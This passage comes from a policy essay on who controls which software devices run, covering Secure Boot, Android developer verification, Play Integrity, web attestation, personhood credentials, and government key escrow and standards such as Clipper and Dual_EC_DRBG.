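The argument shows that vendors had a motive and a tool, but it is weaker on why customers would accept the result. Varian had observed that when printer makers lock out other firms' ink, competition pushes them to sell printers more cheaply, so buyers get some of the money back. But he also warned, in a passage Anderson quotes, that this depends on competition between the makers, and that the markets for operating systems and for music and video were highly concentrated. Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted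 Computing* (2003), an unsigned reply to the critics, accused Anderson of spreading falsehoods, such as that the system would delete unauthorised files or stop them from running. Schoen agreed that nothing in the specifications prevented a PC from running any program. Software companies could choose to build deletion on top of the design, but it was not part of the design itself.

### Owner override

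Schoen accepted most of the design but objected to attestation that the owner could not control. One of his examples was Samba, a free program that lets a Linux machine share files with Windows PCs. Its developers had worked out Microsoft's network protocol by studying it. If Windows could require attestation from the machine at the other end, Microsoft could block Samba permanently.

Attestation could hurt small platforms even if nobody intended it to. Schoen (2004) explained in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* that a service has to study each system before accepting it, and that proving a new system is as secure as the old one might cost millions of dollars. A bank would pay to study Windows but not a system that 1% of its customers use. That system then becomes less useful and loses more users. Without attestation, a small platform's developers can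 make it compatible themselves, as Samba's did, but attestation means they also need approval from the bank, which has little to gain from giving it.

As a remedy, Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed letting a computer's owner tell the chip to sign an attestation as if its registers held values the owner chose. Suppose Ana runs Linux, but her bank accepts only Windows. She could choose the fingerprint of the Windows system the bank expects, and the bank would let her in. She would have to be physically present, so a virus could not do the same. The bank would no longer know which software Ana was running, but it could still detect changes made without her knowledge. An employer that owned its staff's laptops would hold the override and could still enforce its rules on them.

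Unlimited Freedom replied that this was like fixing certificates by letting anyone forge them. The comparison is right when the remote party has reason to distrust the computer's owner, as a game server does. A research project that borrows volunteers' computers could not be sure that the volunteers had done the calculations honestly. But a bank that mainly worries about viruses would keep much of the benefit. The override would still have to apply only to the exact software Ana had approved, because if her chip reported Windows whatever she ran, it would also hide a virus that arrived later. Fraudsters could also talk people into using the override, and LWN's *The EFF's report on trusted computing* doubted that many users would learn to use it safely.

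In *Owner Override*, the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold instead proposed a legal rule that would let services receive truthful attestations but forbid them to reject software for reasons unrelated to security. For example, AOL could not refuse Yahoo's messaging program if it was just as secure. The rule would preserve the honest uses that an override destroys, but a regulator would have to detect when companies disguised commercial refusals as security decisions. Bechtold was unsure which approach was better. The industry adopted neither, and Schoen reported that the companies in the Trusted Computing Group had resisted the override.

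### What the industry built

Microsoft never released NGSCB as announced. In 2004 it said it would rework the design, because customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs to use it. The main part to reach Windows Vista, in 2007, was BitLocker, which encrypts the disk. BitLocker can have the security chip release the key only if the start-up software is unchanged. The chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), spread from business laptops to most PCs. Windows 11 has officially required one since 2021.

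The power to block software at start-up came separately, through UEFI, the standard for the firmware that starts a modern PC. Its Secure Boot feature reached most buyers with Windows 8 in 2012. It relies on four sets of keys and lists:

- The platform key, at the top, authorises changes to the key exchange keys. According to the security company Eclypsium, it belongs to the PC maker and not to Microsoft.
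- Key exchange keys authorise changes to the two lists below. Microsoft holds one on every Windows PC.
- The signature database, db, lists the certificates that the firmware trusts. As Garrett, in *Secure boot certificate rollover is real but probably won't hurt you*, explains, the firmware accepts a program whose signature leads back to one of them, unless somebody has revoked it.
- The revocation list, dbx, names programs that the firmware must refuse despite a valid signature.

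Linux distributions could not realistically get their own keys into every new PC, so they rely on one of Microsoft's. Microsoft signs a small program called shim, which contains the distribution's key and uses it to check everything that loads next. The distribution can therefore update its kernel without asking Microsoft, but it needs a new signature whenever it changes shim.

Microsoft's certification rules for Windows 8 required makers of ordinary PCs to let an owner who was physically present turn Secure Boot off or install other keys. The same rules prohibited turning it off on tablets with ARM processors, so buyers could not replace the tablets' operating system, Windows RT, with Linux. Windows RT accepted new applications only from Microsoft's store. The tablets sold badly, and Microsoft wrote off $900 million in 2013 and soon abandoned them.

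Owners of ordinary PCs do have freedom, but it depends partly on a policy that Microsoft can change. For Windows 10, Microsoft let PC makers decide whether to include the option to turn Secure Boot off, and most kept it. Owners can also install their own keys. One Linux user, linuxtardis (2025), in *Old hardware?*, describes adding a personal signing key to a ThinkPad, but commenters on Edge (2025), in *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration*, thought this was rare because most people use the shim that comes with their distribution.

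### The original certificates expire

Microsoft's first Secure Boot certificates expired in 2026. All Windows devices had carried the same set since the feature began, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*. The key exchange certificate expired on June 24. The certificate used to sign shim, the program that starts Linux under Secure Boot, expired on June 27, as the Linux developer Steve (2026) had warned. The certificate for Windows's own boot loader expired on October 19.

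Working PCs still started after their Secure Boot certificates expired. According to the Debian wiki (2026), the UEFI specification expects firmware to ignore expiry dates, and a PC has no reliable clock at that stage of startup. The effect is more gradual, because a PC without the replacement certificates still installs ordinary updates but can no longer receive repairs to its boot software or additions to the revocation list, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026).

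Linux suppliers prepared for the change. Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* describes a shim, released on June 10, that is signed under both the old and the new certificates and starts on a machine with either. Microsoft no longer signs with the old key, so a later shim, even one with a security fix, will not start under Secure Boot on a PC that has only the old certificate.

Most PCs can get the new certificates automatically. Edge reported in July 2025 that about 98% of attempts to update the key exchange key through Linux's firmware service had succeeded, as had about 99% of attempts to update db. But at least one manufacturer had lost the secret half of its platform key, so it could no longer approve changes in the normal way. If a PC's maker has abandoned it, the owner may be able to load the new certificate by hand or, against Microsoft's advice, turn Secure Boot off.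 The owner of a fully locked device would have neither option if the company that controlled it lost its key or went out of business.

### What Secure Boot has stopped

Secure Boot targets bootkits, malicious programs that load before the operating system and can hide from it. Older bootkits overwrote the code at the start of the disk, which the firmware of the time ran without checking. One of them, TDL4, infected more than four million PCs in early 2011. A PC with Secure Boot turned on won't start this kind of program.

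Bootkits are now uncommon, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to Secure Boot. Most criminals do not need a bootkit, because they can steal passwords or encrypt a company's files with programs that run after the computer has started, when Secure Boot no longer checks anything. Anderson anticipated this in 2003, noting that viruses spread by misusing features of legitimate programs such as Outlook.

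Attackers who want a bootkit look for old programs that still have a valid signature. BlackLotus, a bootkit that researchers analysed in 2023, carried a flawed copy of Microsoft's boot loader. Microsoft had fixed the flaw but had not revoked the old copies. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (July 2026) described 11 old shims with similar problems, which Microsoft had signed for Linux distributions, diagnostic tools and other products. Any PC that trusted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party software would start them, whatever its operating system, so an attacker could bring a copy. ESET reported the shims on February 16, and Microsoft revoked them on June 9, 113 days later.

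In Varian's terms, this was a weakest-link problem, because the start-up security of most PCs depended on the least secure program that Microsoft had signed and not yet revoked. An owner who had replaced Microsoft's certificates with a personal key would have been safe from these shims all along, although some graphics cards need Microsoft's certificate to start. But a single update from Microsoft could protect every PC that installed it, and thousands of separate key-holders could not have acted as quickly. AI-enabled attackers are likely to make the problem worse, since they can search a large stock of old signed programs for known flaws with little effort.

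### How the predictions turned out

Some of the entries below were warnings about what the technology would make possible, not firm forecasts.

| Prediction or warning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The security chip would spread and move into the main processor (Anderson) | Windows 11 requires a TPM, and many processors include one | Borne out |
| Trusted computing would not cure viruses or spam (Anderson) | Both remain common | Borne out |
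| By 2008 owners might find it intolerable to turn the system off (Anderson) | Most owners could ignore the chip in 2008, though some recent games, such as Battlefield 6, require Secure Boot | Failed |
| Publishers would lock music and films to approved players (Anderson) | Music shops largely dropped copy protection for downloads around 2009, but film streaming services still use it | Failed for music, borne out for films |
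| Office documents might open only in Microsoft's software (Anderson) | Microsoft's formats became a published standard that rival programs can read | Failed |
| Companies or courts would delete files remotely (Anderson) | PCs got no general system for this, but Amazon deleted copies of Orwell's *1984* from Kindle e-readers in 2009 | Realized on other devices |
| People would be free to modify Linux but unable to use the result (Anderson) | PC owners can sign their own version or turn Secure Boot off, but many phones and television boxes run Linux that their owners cannot replace | Realized on other devices |
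| Trusted computing would badly hurt smartcard makers (Anderson) | Bank cards and phone SIMs still use smartcard chips | Failed |
| Microsoft could use attestation to shut out Samba (Schoen) | Samba still works with Windows | Failed |
| Services would demand proof of which software a customer runs (Schoen) | Websites rarely ask this of PCs, but many phone apps do | Realized on other devices |
| Attestation would arrive late and might never become popular (Unlimited Freedom) | Employers use it on their own PCs, but few outside services require it | Borne out on PCs |

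The critics often predicted correctly what companies would do with control, but they were wrong about which devices would provide it. Amazon was able to delete a book without Palladium because it already controlled the Kindle's software and the shop that supplied its books. Anderson's broadest forecast, that established companies would gain and innovation would slow, is impossible to judge. The largest technology companies became far more powerful, but mostly through online services, app stores and data, and it is unclear how much the security chip contributed.

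### What kept the PC open

Attestation probably stayed off the PC mainly because it was technically difficult. A service has to know which fingerprints to accept, but PCs have a huge number of combinations of firmware, drivers and software, and every update changes some of them. Unlimited Freedom predicted that attestation would arrive last because the system of keys and certificates would take so long to build. Attestation did become common on phones, where a few companies control the hardware and software. That fits the explanation well, though phones differ from PCs in many other ways.

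Business customers had the clearest influence on NGSCB, if Microsoft's account is accurate. They did not want to rewrite their old programs, and a security system that few programs used had little value. Microsoft had reason to prefer this explanation after two years of public criticism, but its decision to keep BitLocker, which needed no changes to other programs, supports it.

Protest had mixed results. Anderson reports that early TCPA developers expected to use blacklists against unlicensed software, and that Microsoft denied any such plan after a public outcry. Campaigners failed to win owner override, and the best evidence that they made a difference comes from 2011. That September, Matthew Garrett, then a developer at Red Hat, warned that Microsoft's Windows 8 rules did not require PC makers to let owners turn Secure Boot off. By December the rules required them to do so on ordinary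 PCs. The timing suggests that the protest worked, although Microsoft may have had other reasons.

Competition law helped Samba. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose the protocols that rival servers needed, and after a court upheld the decision in 2007, Samba's developers obtained the documentation. Anderson had feared that enforcement would come too late to matter. The American settlement was weaker on disclosure. Bechtold notes that it let Microsoft withhold some security interfaces, as long as preventing competition wasn't the only purpose. Anderson thought this gave the company a reason to label everything as security.

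The evidence for Secure Boot is less direct. When members of the European Parliament raised the issue, the competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, replied that he had no evidence of a violation and noted that owners could turn the feature off. His reply gave Microsoft a good reason to keep that option on PCs, where it was dominant. Microsoft locked its tablets, where it had a small market share and much less to fear from regulators. But it also had few business customers on tablets who might want to install Linux or an older version of Windows, so we can't tell from the difference between PCs and tablets whether the law or the customers mattered more.

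## Who decides which software phones and websites accept?

PC owners were already used to installing whatever software they liked, so Microsoft had to accommodate them when it introduced Secure Boot. Apple had no such constraint when it opened its App Store for the iPhone in 2008. Every app in the store has needed Apple's approval since then, and ordinary iPhone owners had no other source of apps. Google ran its own store for Android, Google Play, but also let owners sideload apps, which means installing them from another store, a website or a file. In 2026 Google began to restrict sideloading, citing fraud.

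### Google's identity rule for Android

Frey (2025) announced in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* that Google would require every app on certified devices to come from a developer whose identity Google had verified. Certified devices have passed Google's compatibility tests and carry its apps, and they include most Android phones sold outside China. Developers must show a government ID and pay a one-time fee of $25, according to Mehta (2026) in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*. They also register each app and prove that they hold its signing key. Google confirms who the developer is but does not review the app, and Frey compares this to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search.

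Android could already recognise developers without knowing their names. *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (2026) explains that each developer generates a signing key, and a phone accepts an update only if the same key signed the installed version. An anonymous developer can therefore build a reputation that nobody can use without the key. But the key doesn't show whether a new app called "Bank Security Check" comes from a bank. Google's register links the key to a legal person, so Google can ban that person as well as the app. Someone who steals a registered key can still issue forged apps under its owner's identity.

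A reduced form of the rule took effect on September 30, 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. In March, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) still described a rule covering every app installed in those countries. By June, Google had limited the start to installations from seven participating stores: Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Vivo and Transsion. According to *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026), the worldwide rollout will begin with the same stores in January 2027 and reach all other sources over several months. It applies to Android versions as old as 7.0, released in 2016.

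Google says that registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installs. A fairly small number of popular apps could make up most of those installs, and the rest could be spread across a great many small programs. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without showing an ID. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that Google has raised the limit on these accounts from 20 devices to 50.

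Owners can still install unregistered apps. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, describes the route, which Google calls the advanced flow:

1. The owner turns on developer mode in the phone's settings.
2. The owner confirms that nobody is coaching them through the change.
3. The owner restarts the phone and unlocks it again, which cuts off any call or remote connection.
4. The owner waits 24 hours.
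5. The owner confirms the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

After that, the phone shows a warning before each unregistered app, with a button to install it anyway. Owners can avoid the wait by installing the app from a computer with adb, a developers' tool. Forsythe (2025) adds in *Let's talk security* that employers can install unregistered apps on the phones they manage.

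### What the malware figures measure

Frey justified the rule in August 2025 with an analysis that found over 50 times more malware from internet-sideloaded sources than on Google Play. By March 2026 Google's figure had risen to over 90 times. Google didn't explain in either announcement what it counted, which could be malicious installs, infected phones or distinct malicious files. Counting files could make sideloading look much worse relative to Google Play than counting infections would, because a gang that alters its app slightly for each victim produces a thousand different files for a thousand infections, while a bad app on Google Play may be one file on a million phones.

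Older measurements that state their method found smaller gaps. Google's security report for 2018 counted affected devices. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) used records from 12 million phones that ran a security company's product between June and September 2019, and counted an app as unwanted if enough antivirus programs flagged it.

| Source | Comparison with Google Play | Size of the gap |
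|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Devices with a harmful app, among those that also installed apps from elsewhere | 8 times |
| Kotzias and colleagues, 2019 data | Unwanted share of apps from alternative stores (3.2% against 0.6%) | About 5 times |
| Kotzias and colleagues, 2019 data | Unwanted share of apps downloaded from the web (3.8% against 0.6%) | About 6 times |
| Frey, 2025 | Malware from internet sideloading, method not stated | Over 50 times |
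| Google, 2026 | Malware from sideloaded sources, method not stated | Over 90 times |

Even within the 2019 data, the gap depends on the measure. Alternative stores supplied 5.7% of all installs and 10.4% of unwanted ones, while Google Play supplied 87% and 67%. By those shares, an install from an alternative store was only 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. But Kotzias and colleagues counted annoying advertising apps together with programs that empty bank accounts. They also had data from few phones in Indonesia, one of the four countries where Google started.

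A narrower figure supports Google's case better. In its review of 2024, Google reported that over 95% of installs from the main malware families linked to financial fraud came through browsers, messaging apps and file managers. Google (2025) describes a common scam in Southeast Asia in which a caller claims the victim's bank account is in danger and talks the victim into sideloading a "verification app". The app reads the phone's notifications, including the bank's login codes, which the caller uses to take the money.

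Identity checks would probably remove only part of the difference in safety between Google Play and other sources. Google Play began to require them in 2023, but it was already several times safer in 2018 and 2019. It also scans and reviews apps, and people who sideload may take more risks in general. Kotzias and colleagues found that Amazon's and Vivo's stores were almost as safe as Google Play, while users of some other large stores were up to 19 times as likely to encounter an unwanted app. That suggests a store's own screening can provide much of the protection without a central register.

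Verification helps mainly by making banned developer accounts harder to replace. Google says its scanner, Play Protect, found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025. Under the new rule, a gang needs another identity each time Google closes its account. Suppose a borrowed identity and the fee together cost $225, and each victim loses $3,000. The gang then profits if it catches at least one victim for every 13 accounts Google closes. Verification would ruin schemes that earn a few cents per phone, but it would stop bank fraud only if Google closed accounts quickly or identities were hard to borrow.

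The 24-hour wait may do more against the scam calls, because the caller has to keep the victim frightened for a day. Google could impose a wait without any register, though it would then also delay people who download a legitimate app from its maker's website. Blocking apps based on the permissions they request would be more precise. In 2024 Google began a trial in Singapore in which Play Protect blocked apps downloaded through browsers and messaging services if they requested permission to read text messages or notifications, or to control the screen. Scammers respond by persuading victims to turn Play Protect off, and Google has made it harder to turn off during calls.

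Results from the four countries cannot settle the matter yet, because the scam apps come mostly through browsers and messages, and Google has so far applied the rule only to stores. The 2027 expansion will allow a better test if Google publishes fraud rates for each country before and after the change and explains how it measured them.

AI plays little part in Google's stated case, and neither Frey's announcement nor Forsythe's account of the advanced flow mentions it. Forsythe cites a survey in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion, but those figures cover scams of every kind. AI could strengthen the case because it makes scam calls and new versions of malware easier to produce, but it also makes identity documents easier to forge, which weakens the check. And an AI-enabled attacker who finds a flaw in a browser or a registered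 app doesn't need the victim to install anything, so the rule does nothing against the kind of attack AISI tested.

### Can owners and developers refuse?

F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, usually compiles apps from their published code and signs them itself. heise's *F-Droid* reports the store's objection that it cannot take over the apps' identities on their developers' behalf or force volunteers to register with Google. F-Droid predicted that the rule would end the project in its current form. The project is still running and in September 2026 announced the largest update to its app in a decade, but Google has not yet extended the rule to F-Droid. Some developers have decided not to register, including the team behind NewPipe, an app that plays YouTube videos without advertisements. *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta,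 2026) reports that NewPipe now warns its users about the rule and points them to ways around it.

The campaign Keep Android Open (2026) sent Google a letter in February with 54 signatories, including the EFF and the Tor Project. The signatories warn that Google would hold a list of all Android developers that governments could demand. People in some sanctioned countries could not register, they add, and activists might not dare to. They also object that Google could shut a developer out of every channel with one decision. That would be a real change, because a developer whom Google bans from its store can currently offer the same app elsewhere. Their claim that there is no evidence that existing safeguards fall short is less convincing. Google's fraud figures are some evidence that the safeguards do fall short, although they do not show that a register is the right remedy.

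Android owners who complete a nine-step opt-out once can install unregistered apps indefinitely. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google had begun to release this option by October. Keep Android Open's front page claims that Google will block every unregistered app on every device "with no opt-out", which is false for owners. The same page lists the nine steps but says that the option has not shipped.

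The claim is closer to the truth for developers. They cannot exempt their own apps, and they have to persuade each new user to change a hidden setting and come back the next day, which most people will not bother to do, however good the app is.

Keep Android Open has a better argument about who controls the opt-out. It points out that Google delivers the advanced flow through Google Play Services, which it can update without a new version of Android. Google could therefore lengthen the wait or remove the route without asking owners. So far it has instead loosened its plan of August 2025 by adding the advanced flow, raising the hobbyist limit and delaying the rule for most sources. As with Secure Boot in 2011, protest seems to have won an opt-out that depends on the company's policy.

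### Phones that Google has not certified

An owner can also avoid the identity rule by replacing the phone's operating system with one that Google has not certified, but may then lose access to some apps. Another Google service, Play Integrity, uses a form of remote attestation to let an app's maker refuse phones based on their software. A bank that uses it doesn't need a list of accepted fingerprints, because Google's servers check the evidence from the phone, which on newer models includes a signed statement from the security hardware. The servers return a result, and the bank decides whether to let the customer in.

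Google issues the proof, and the app's maker chooses which level of proof to require. The basic level accepts many modified systems, while the next level accepts only certified ones. On recent versions of Android, the strongest level also requires a security update from the past year. The proof doesn't reveal the owner's name to the bank, but Google learns which app requested it.

GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Google's Pixel phones, fails the middle level because it is not certified, even though it adds protections against attacks on memory and delivers patches quickly. It runs Google's apps without the special privileges they have on a certified phone, which appeals to users but is also one reason Google would not certify it. Its users therefore cannot use Google's contactless payments or some banking apps. A certified phone that has had no security updates for several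 years can still pass the same level. Schoen described almost this case in 2003, when he warned that a bank's server would treat a more secure system like an infected one.

Banks have a reasonable motive for relying on Google's verdict, which saves them from studying every operating system. They often bear the cost of fraud, and malware with full control of a phone can read what their apps display. But Android also lets an app check the phone's security hardware directly, and GrapheneOS publishes the fingerprints that a bank would need to recognise it. A few app makers have added these fingerprints. For most, testing another system costs more than its few users would bring in. A bank could also lower the transfer limit on an unfamiliar phone, which would contain its losses without turning the customer away.

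The two Google systems are more restrictive together than either is alone. People who stay on certified Android can avoid the identity rule only in the ways Google allows, and if they leave to avoid it, they may lose access to a bank.

### Apple's review and European law

Apple checks the app as well as the developer. Its staff and automated tools examine each app for malware, but they also enforce rules about payments, content and competition with the phone's own features. iPhones only run software with a signature that traces back to Apple, so outside the few places with special rules, a developer Apple rejects has no practical way to reach the public. The US attorney general asked Apple to remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers. Apple removed it in October 2025, and new users could not get it anywhere else.

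The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Apple since March 2024, requires the largest platforms to let people install apps and app stores from outside their own store. Article 6(4) allows security measures only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Apple responded by allowing other stores in the EU and letting some large developers distribute apps from their websites. It kept a check called notarization, in which software and staff examine each app for malware, fraud and misleading claims. This review is narrower than the App Store's and mostly doesn't cover an app's content or business model, but people still can't install an app on an iPhone unless Apple has notarized it.

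European law has therefore weakened Apple's control over app sales more than its control over which apps an iPhone will run. In 2025 Apple cited sanctions rules when it cut off the developer of iTorrent, a file-sharing app available from an alternative store. Apple could do this because apps from alternative stores still need its signature. Apple also notarizes programs for the Mac, but a Mac's owner can open an unapproved program through the settings. Apple could offer the same choice on the iPhone, perhaps with a delay like Google's, although a phone is a more tempting target for scam callers because it receives the codes that confirm payments.

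Google's rule is milder than what Apple does in Europe, since Google does not review the app and gives owners a way around the rule. The European Pirate Party (2026) has nevertheless asked the European Commission to investigate whether the rule breaches Article 6(4). If it did investigate, Google would need more than an unexplained ratio to show that a register prevents fraud that a waiting period and limits on dangerous permissions would not. Mehta reports that the Commission has already fined Google €430 million over app distribution.

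### Proof for websites

Websites have had less power to choose their visitors' software, because a browser can describe itself however its user likes. Gundelach and colleagues removed one label from an automated browser and got it into many sites that had blocked it. In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website ask for a signed statement about the device and software behind a visit instead of relying on the browser's description of itself. The browser would get the statement from an attester such as Google Play. The engineers hoped to catch bots that click on advertisements or write fake reviews.

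The statement would not have identified the visitor, but people with an unusual browser or operating system might have found no attester willing to vouch for them. As a safeguard, the engineers considered having browsers withhold the statement on a small share of visits. At 5%, a site that turned away everyone without a statement would also lose 5% of its approved visitors, so it would have a reason to keep another way in. Mozilla and several smaller browser makers opposed the plan anyway, and Google withdrew it in November 2023. Google kept a narrower version for web content shown inside Android apps.

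Apple had introduced a similar system a year earlier and met much less protest. Its Private Access Tokens let iPhones and Macs skip the puzzles, known as CAPTCHAs, that websites use to keep out bots. Apple confirms that the device is genuine and the account in good standing, and a separate issuer, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, signs a token. The privacy protection comes from a blind signature. The issuer has a public key (N, e) and a secret number d that reverses the effect of e. The device picks a random token m and a random number r, and then:

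- The device sends the issuer b = m · r^e mod N.
- The issuer returns b^d = m^d · r mod N.
- The device divides by r and is left with the signature s = m^d mod N.
- The website checks that s^e mod N equals m.

With the toy values N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2, the device sends 7, the issuer returns 28, and the device divides by 2 to get 14. The website computes 14^3 = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. This matches m, so the signature is valid. The issuer saw only 7, so it cannot recognise 5 or 14 when the device presents them to a website. Apple can identify the device but not the site, and the site learns only that a trusted issuer vouched for the visitor.

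People without a recent Apple device get no token from this system and have to solve the puzzle instead. That is a small inconvenience while puzzles work, but AI is making them useless. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich built a program that solved every image puzzle it was shown in a widely used version of Google's reCAPTCHA. If sites stop using puzzles, they may start turning away visitors who have no token. A token also doesn't show that a human is present, since an AI agent running on a Mac can get one too.

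Personhood credentials would certify the person instead of the device. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed them in 2024, and for them AI-powered deception was the main reason. An issuer, such as a government, would check that an applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential. The person's device would then hold a secret number k, and show each website a pseudonym

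p = H(k, website's name),

where H is a hash function, together with a mathematical proof that k belongs to a valid credential. The proof reveals neither k nor the person's name. A site always receives the same pseudonym from the same person, so it can allow one account each, but two sites cannot match their pseudonyms.

People who lack documents or refuse a biometric scan may be left out. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues a credential of this type after scanning a person's irises, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans there. Limiting each person to one credential also makes a ban more severe. Someone wrongly banned from a site today can open a new account, but with a single credential the ban could last for life.

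People could still rent their credentials to a bot operator, but requiring credentials would make large frauds expensive. With one issuer, an operator who wants a million accounts on a site has to recruit a million people. If the site accepts ten independent issuers, each person can hold ten credentials, and the operator needs only 100,000 people. More issuers give people an alternative if one refuses them, but they also weaken the limit on bots.

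## What happened when governments held the keys or chose the standards?

Apple removed ICEBlock because a government asked it to, so a state can use a gatekeeper without holding any keys itself. Some governments have gone further: they have tried to keep copies of other people's encryption keys, and they have chosen the mathematics on which other people's security depends. The best-documented cases are American and involve the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects the US government's communications and breaks other people's codes, two jobs that can conflict.

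### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the police a way to listen. Strong encryption was becoming cheap, and the FBI feared that wiretaps would stop working. Clipper used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES, the civilian standard at the time. Five outside experts examined Skipjack and found no significant weakness. Officials promised that nobody would get a key without legal authority and that using the chip would be voluntary.

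Each chip had a serial number and its own key K. The government split this key into two parts so that

K = K1 ⊕ K2,

where ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. If K is 1011 and K1 is the random string 0110, then K2 is 1101. Either part alone reveals nothing about K. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would keep one part and an office of the Treasury the other. A wiretap would then work as follows.

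1. Two phones agree on a fresh session key for the call.
2. The caller's chip encrypts the session key with K, adds its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, encrypts the whole block with a key common to all Clipper chips, and sends it along with the call.
3. The police open the block with the common key and read the serial number.
4. They show both agencies their legal authority, combine the two parts into K, and recover the session key.

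The receiving chip would refuse to decode a call if the checksum was wrong. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try made-up blocks until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for most phone calls but practical for email. The user would then have Skipjack's full protection without the police access that was the government's reason for offering it, because the police would find nonsense in the block. The flaw didn't expose anyone to eavesdroppers.

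Clipper would probably have failed anyway. Buyers had to pay for a phone that the US government could tap, and foreign buyers had even less reason to want one. Free encryption programs such as PGP, released in 1991, stored no keys for the government. In a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. The government became the main customer. Officials replied that many criminals are careless and use whatever their phone comes with. That was a fair point about criminals, but it depended on Clipper becoming the default, which could not happen while the chip was voluntary and few people wanted it.

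The US government then used export controls to press companies to adopt other designs with stored keys, and dropped most of those controls in 2000. The weakened ciphers that American companies had built for export remained in much of the world's software. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using them.

### Why stored keys attract attackers

In 1997 eleven cryptographers and security specialists, including Blaze and Ross Anderson, published the argument that has dominated the debate since. A store of keys gives an intruder one place from which to read everyone's messages, and the people who run it can be bribed or deceived. It also undoes a protection found in well-designed systems. Modern messaging programs delete each key soon after use, so someone who steals a phone today can't decrypt messages recorded last month. If an agency holds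 copies of those keys, a single theft exposes years of past conversations.

Attackers have since gone after systems built for police access. In 2004 and 2005 intruders at Vodafone Greece switched on wiretapping functions inside its telephone exchanges and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 the US government found that Chinese state hackers had broken into several American telephone companies and reached systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps. American officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging. These break-ins involved wiretapping equipment rather than stores of encryption keys, but they show that intelligence services will work hard to exploit access that a government built for itself.

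Police and intelligence agencies reply that society has never let people put their homes beyond the reach of a search warrant. They also have evidence that encryption can make child abuse harder to detect. In 2018 Facebook supplied 16.8 million of the 18.4 million reports of child abuse material that an American clearing house received, and it could make far fewer if it couldn't read its users' messages. Other police figures have been less reliable. The FBI told Congress that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many phones more than once.

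The agencies also point out that companies already guard extremely valuable secrets, such as the signing keys for software updates. This is their best technical argument, but a company may sign an update a few times a month in a locked room, whereas thousands of police forces would need decryption keys every day, often urgently. In 2018, two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed to avoid a store of keys by having a messaging company silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation. Users' keys would not leave their phones in bulk. But the company would have to make its app conceal the extra participant, and anyone who gained control of that function could join any conversation.

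### Britain's order to Apple

In January 2025, the British Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which only the user's devices hold the keys. Without it, Apple holds the keys to most backups and can hand over their contents when it receives a valid legal demand. The Washington Post, which revealed the order that February, reported that it applied to users worldwide.

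Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain rather than build a way in, and it challenged the order before a tribunal. The Home Office wanted the whole case kept secret, but in April the tribunal ruled that the public could know the bare facts. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the Home Office had issued a second order, this time limited to British users, and Apple was still not offering them the setting. The law forbids a company to disclose such an order and officials will not confirm one, so it is hard for outsiders to know what is in force.

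Apple protected its customers abroad by withdrawing the setting, but new customers in Britain lost a defence against anyone who breaks into Apple's servers. The police could also investigate those customers more easily, so the state got part of what it wanted without obtaining a key. Apple could resist the rest because it is very large and had support in Washington, advantages that a small company would not have had.

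### Numbers that nobody explained

A government can also influence security by choosing a standard, without storing anybody's keys. The NSA helped to shape DES in the 1970s. It pushed for a short key, and the published design included tables of numbers whose purpose nobody would explain. Many cryptographers suspected a backdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM, which designed DES, later confirmed that it had known of the method since 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. The unexplained tables had made DES stronger, but the short key, which everyone could see, left it vulnerable. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

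Suspicion was better founded in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST standardised in 2006. Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG starts from a secret number s and two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. It is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work backwards from the result to the number. At each step the generator computes

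s(new) = x(s(old) · P)

output = x(s(new) · Q), with 16 bits removed,

where x( ) takes a point's first coordinate.

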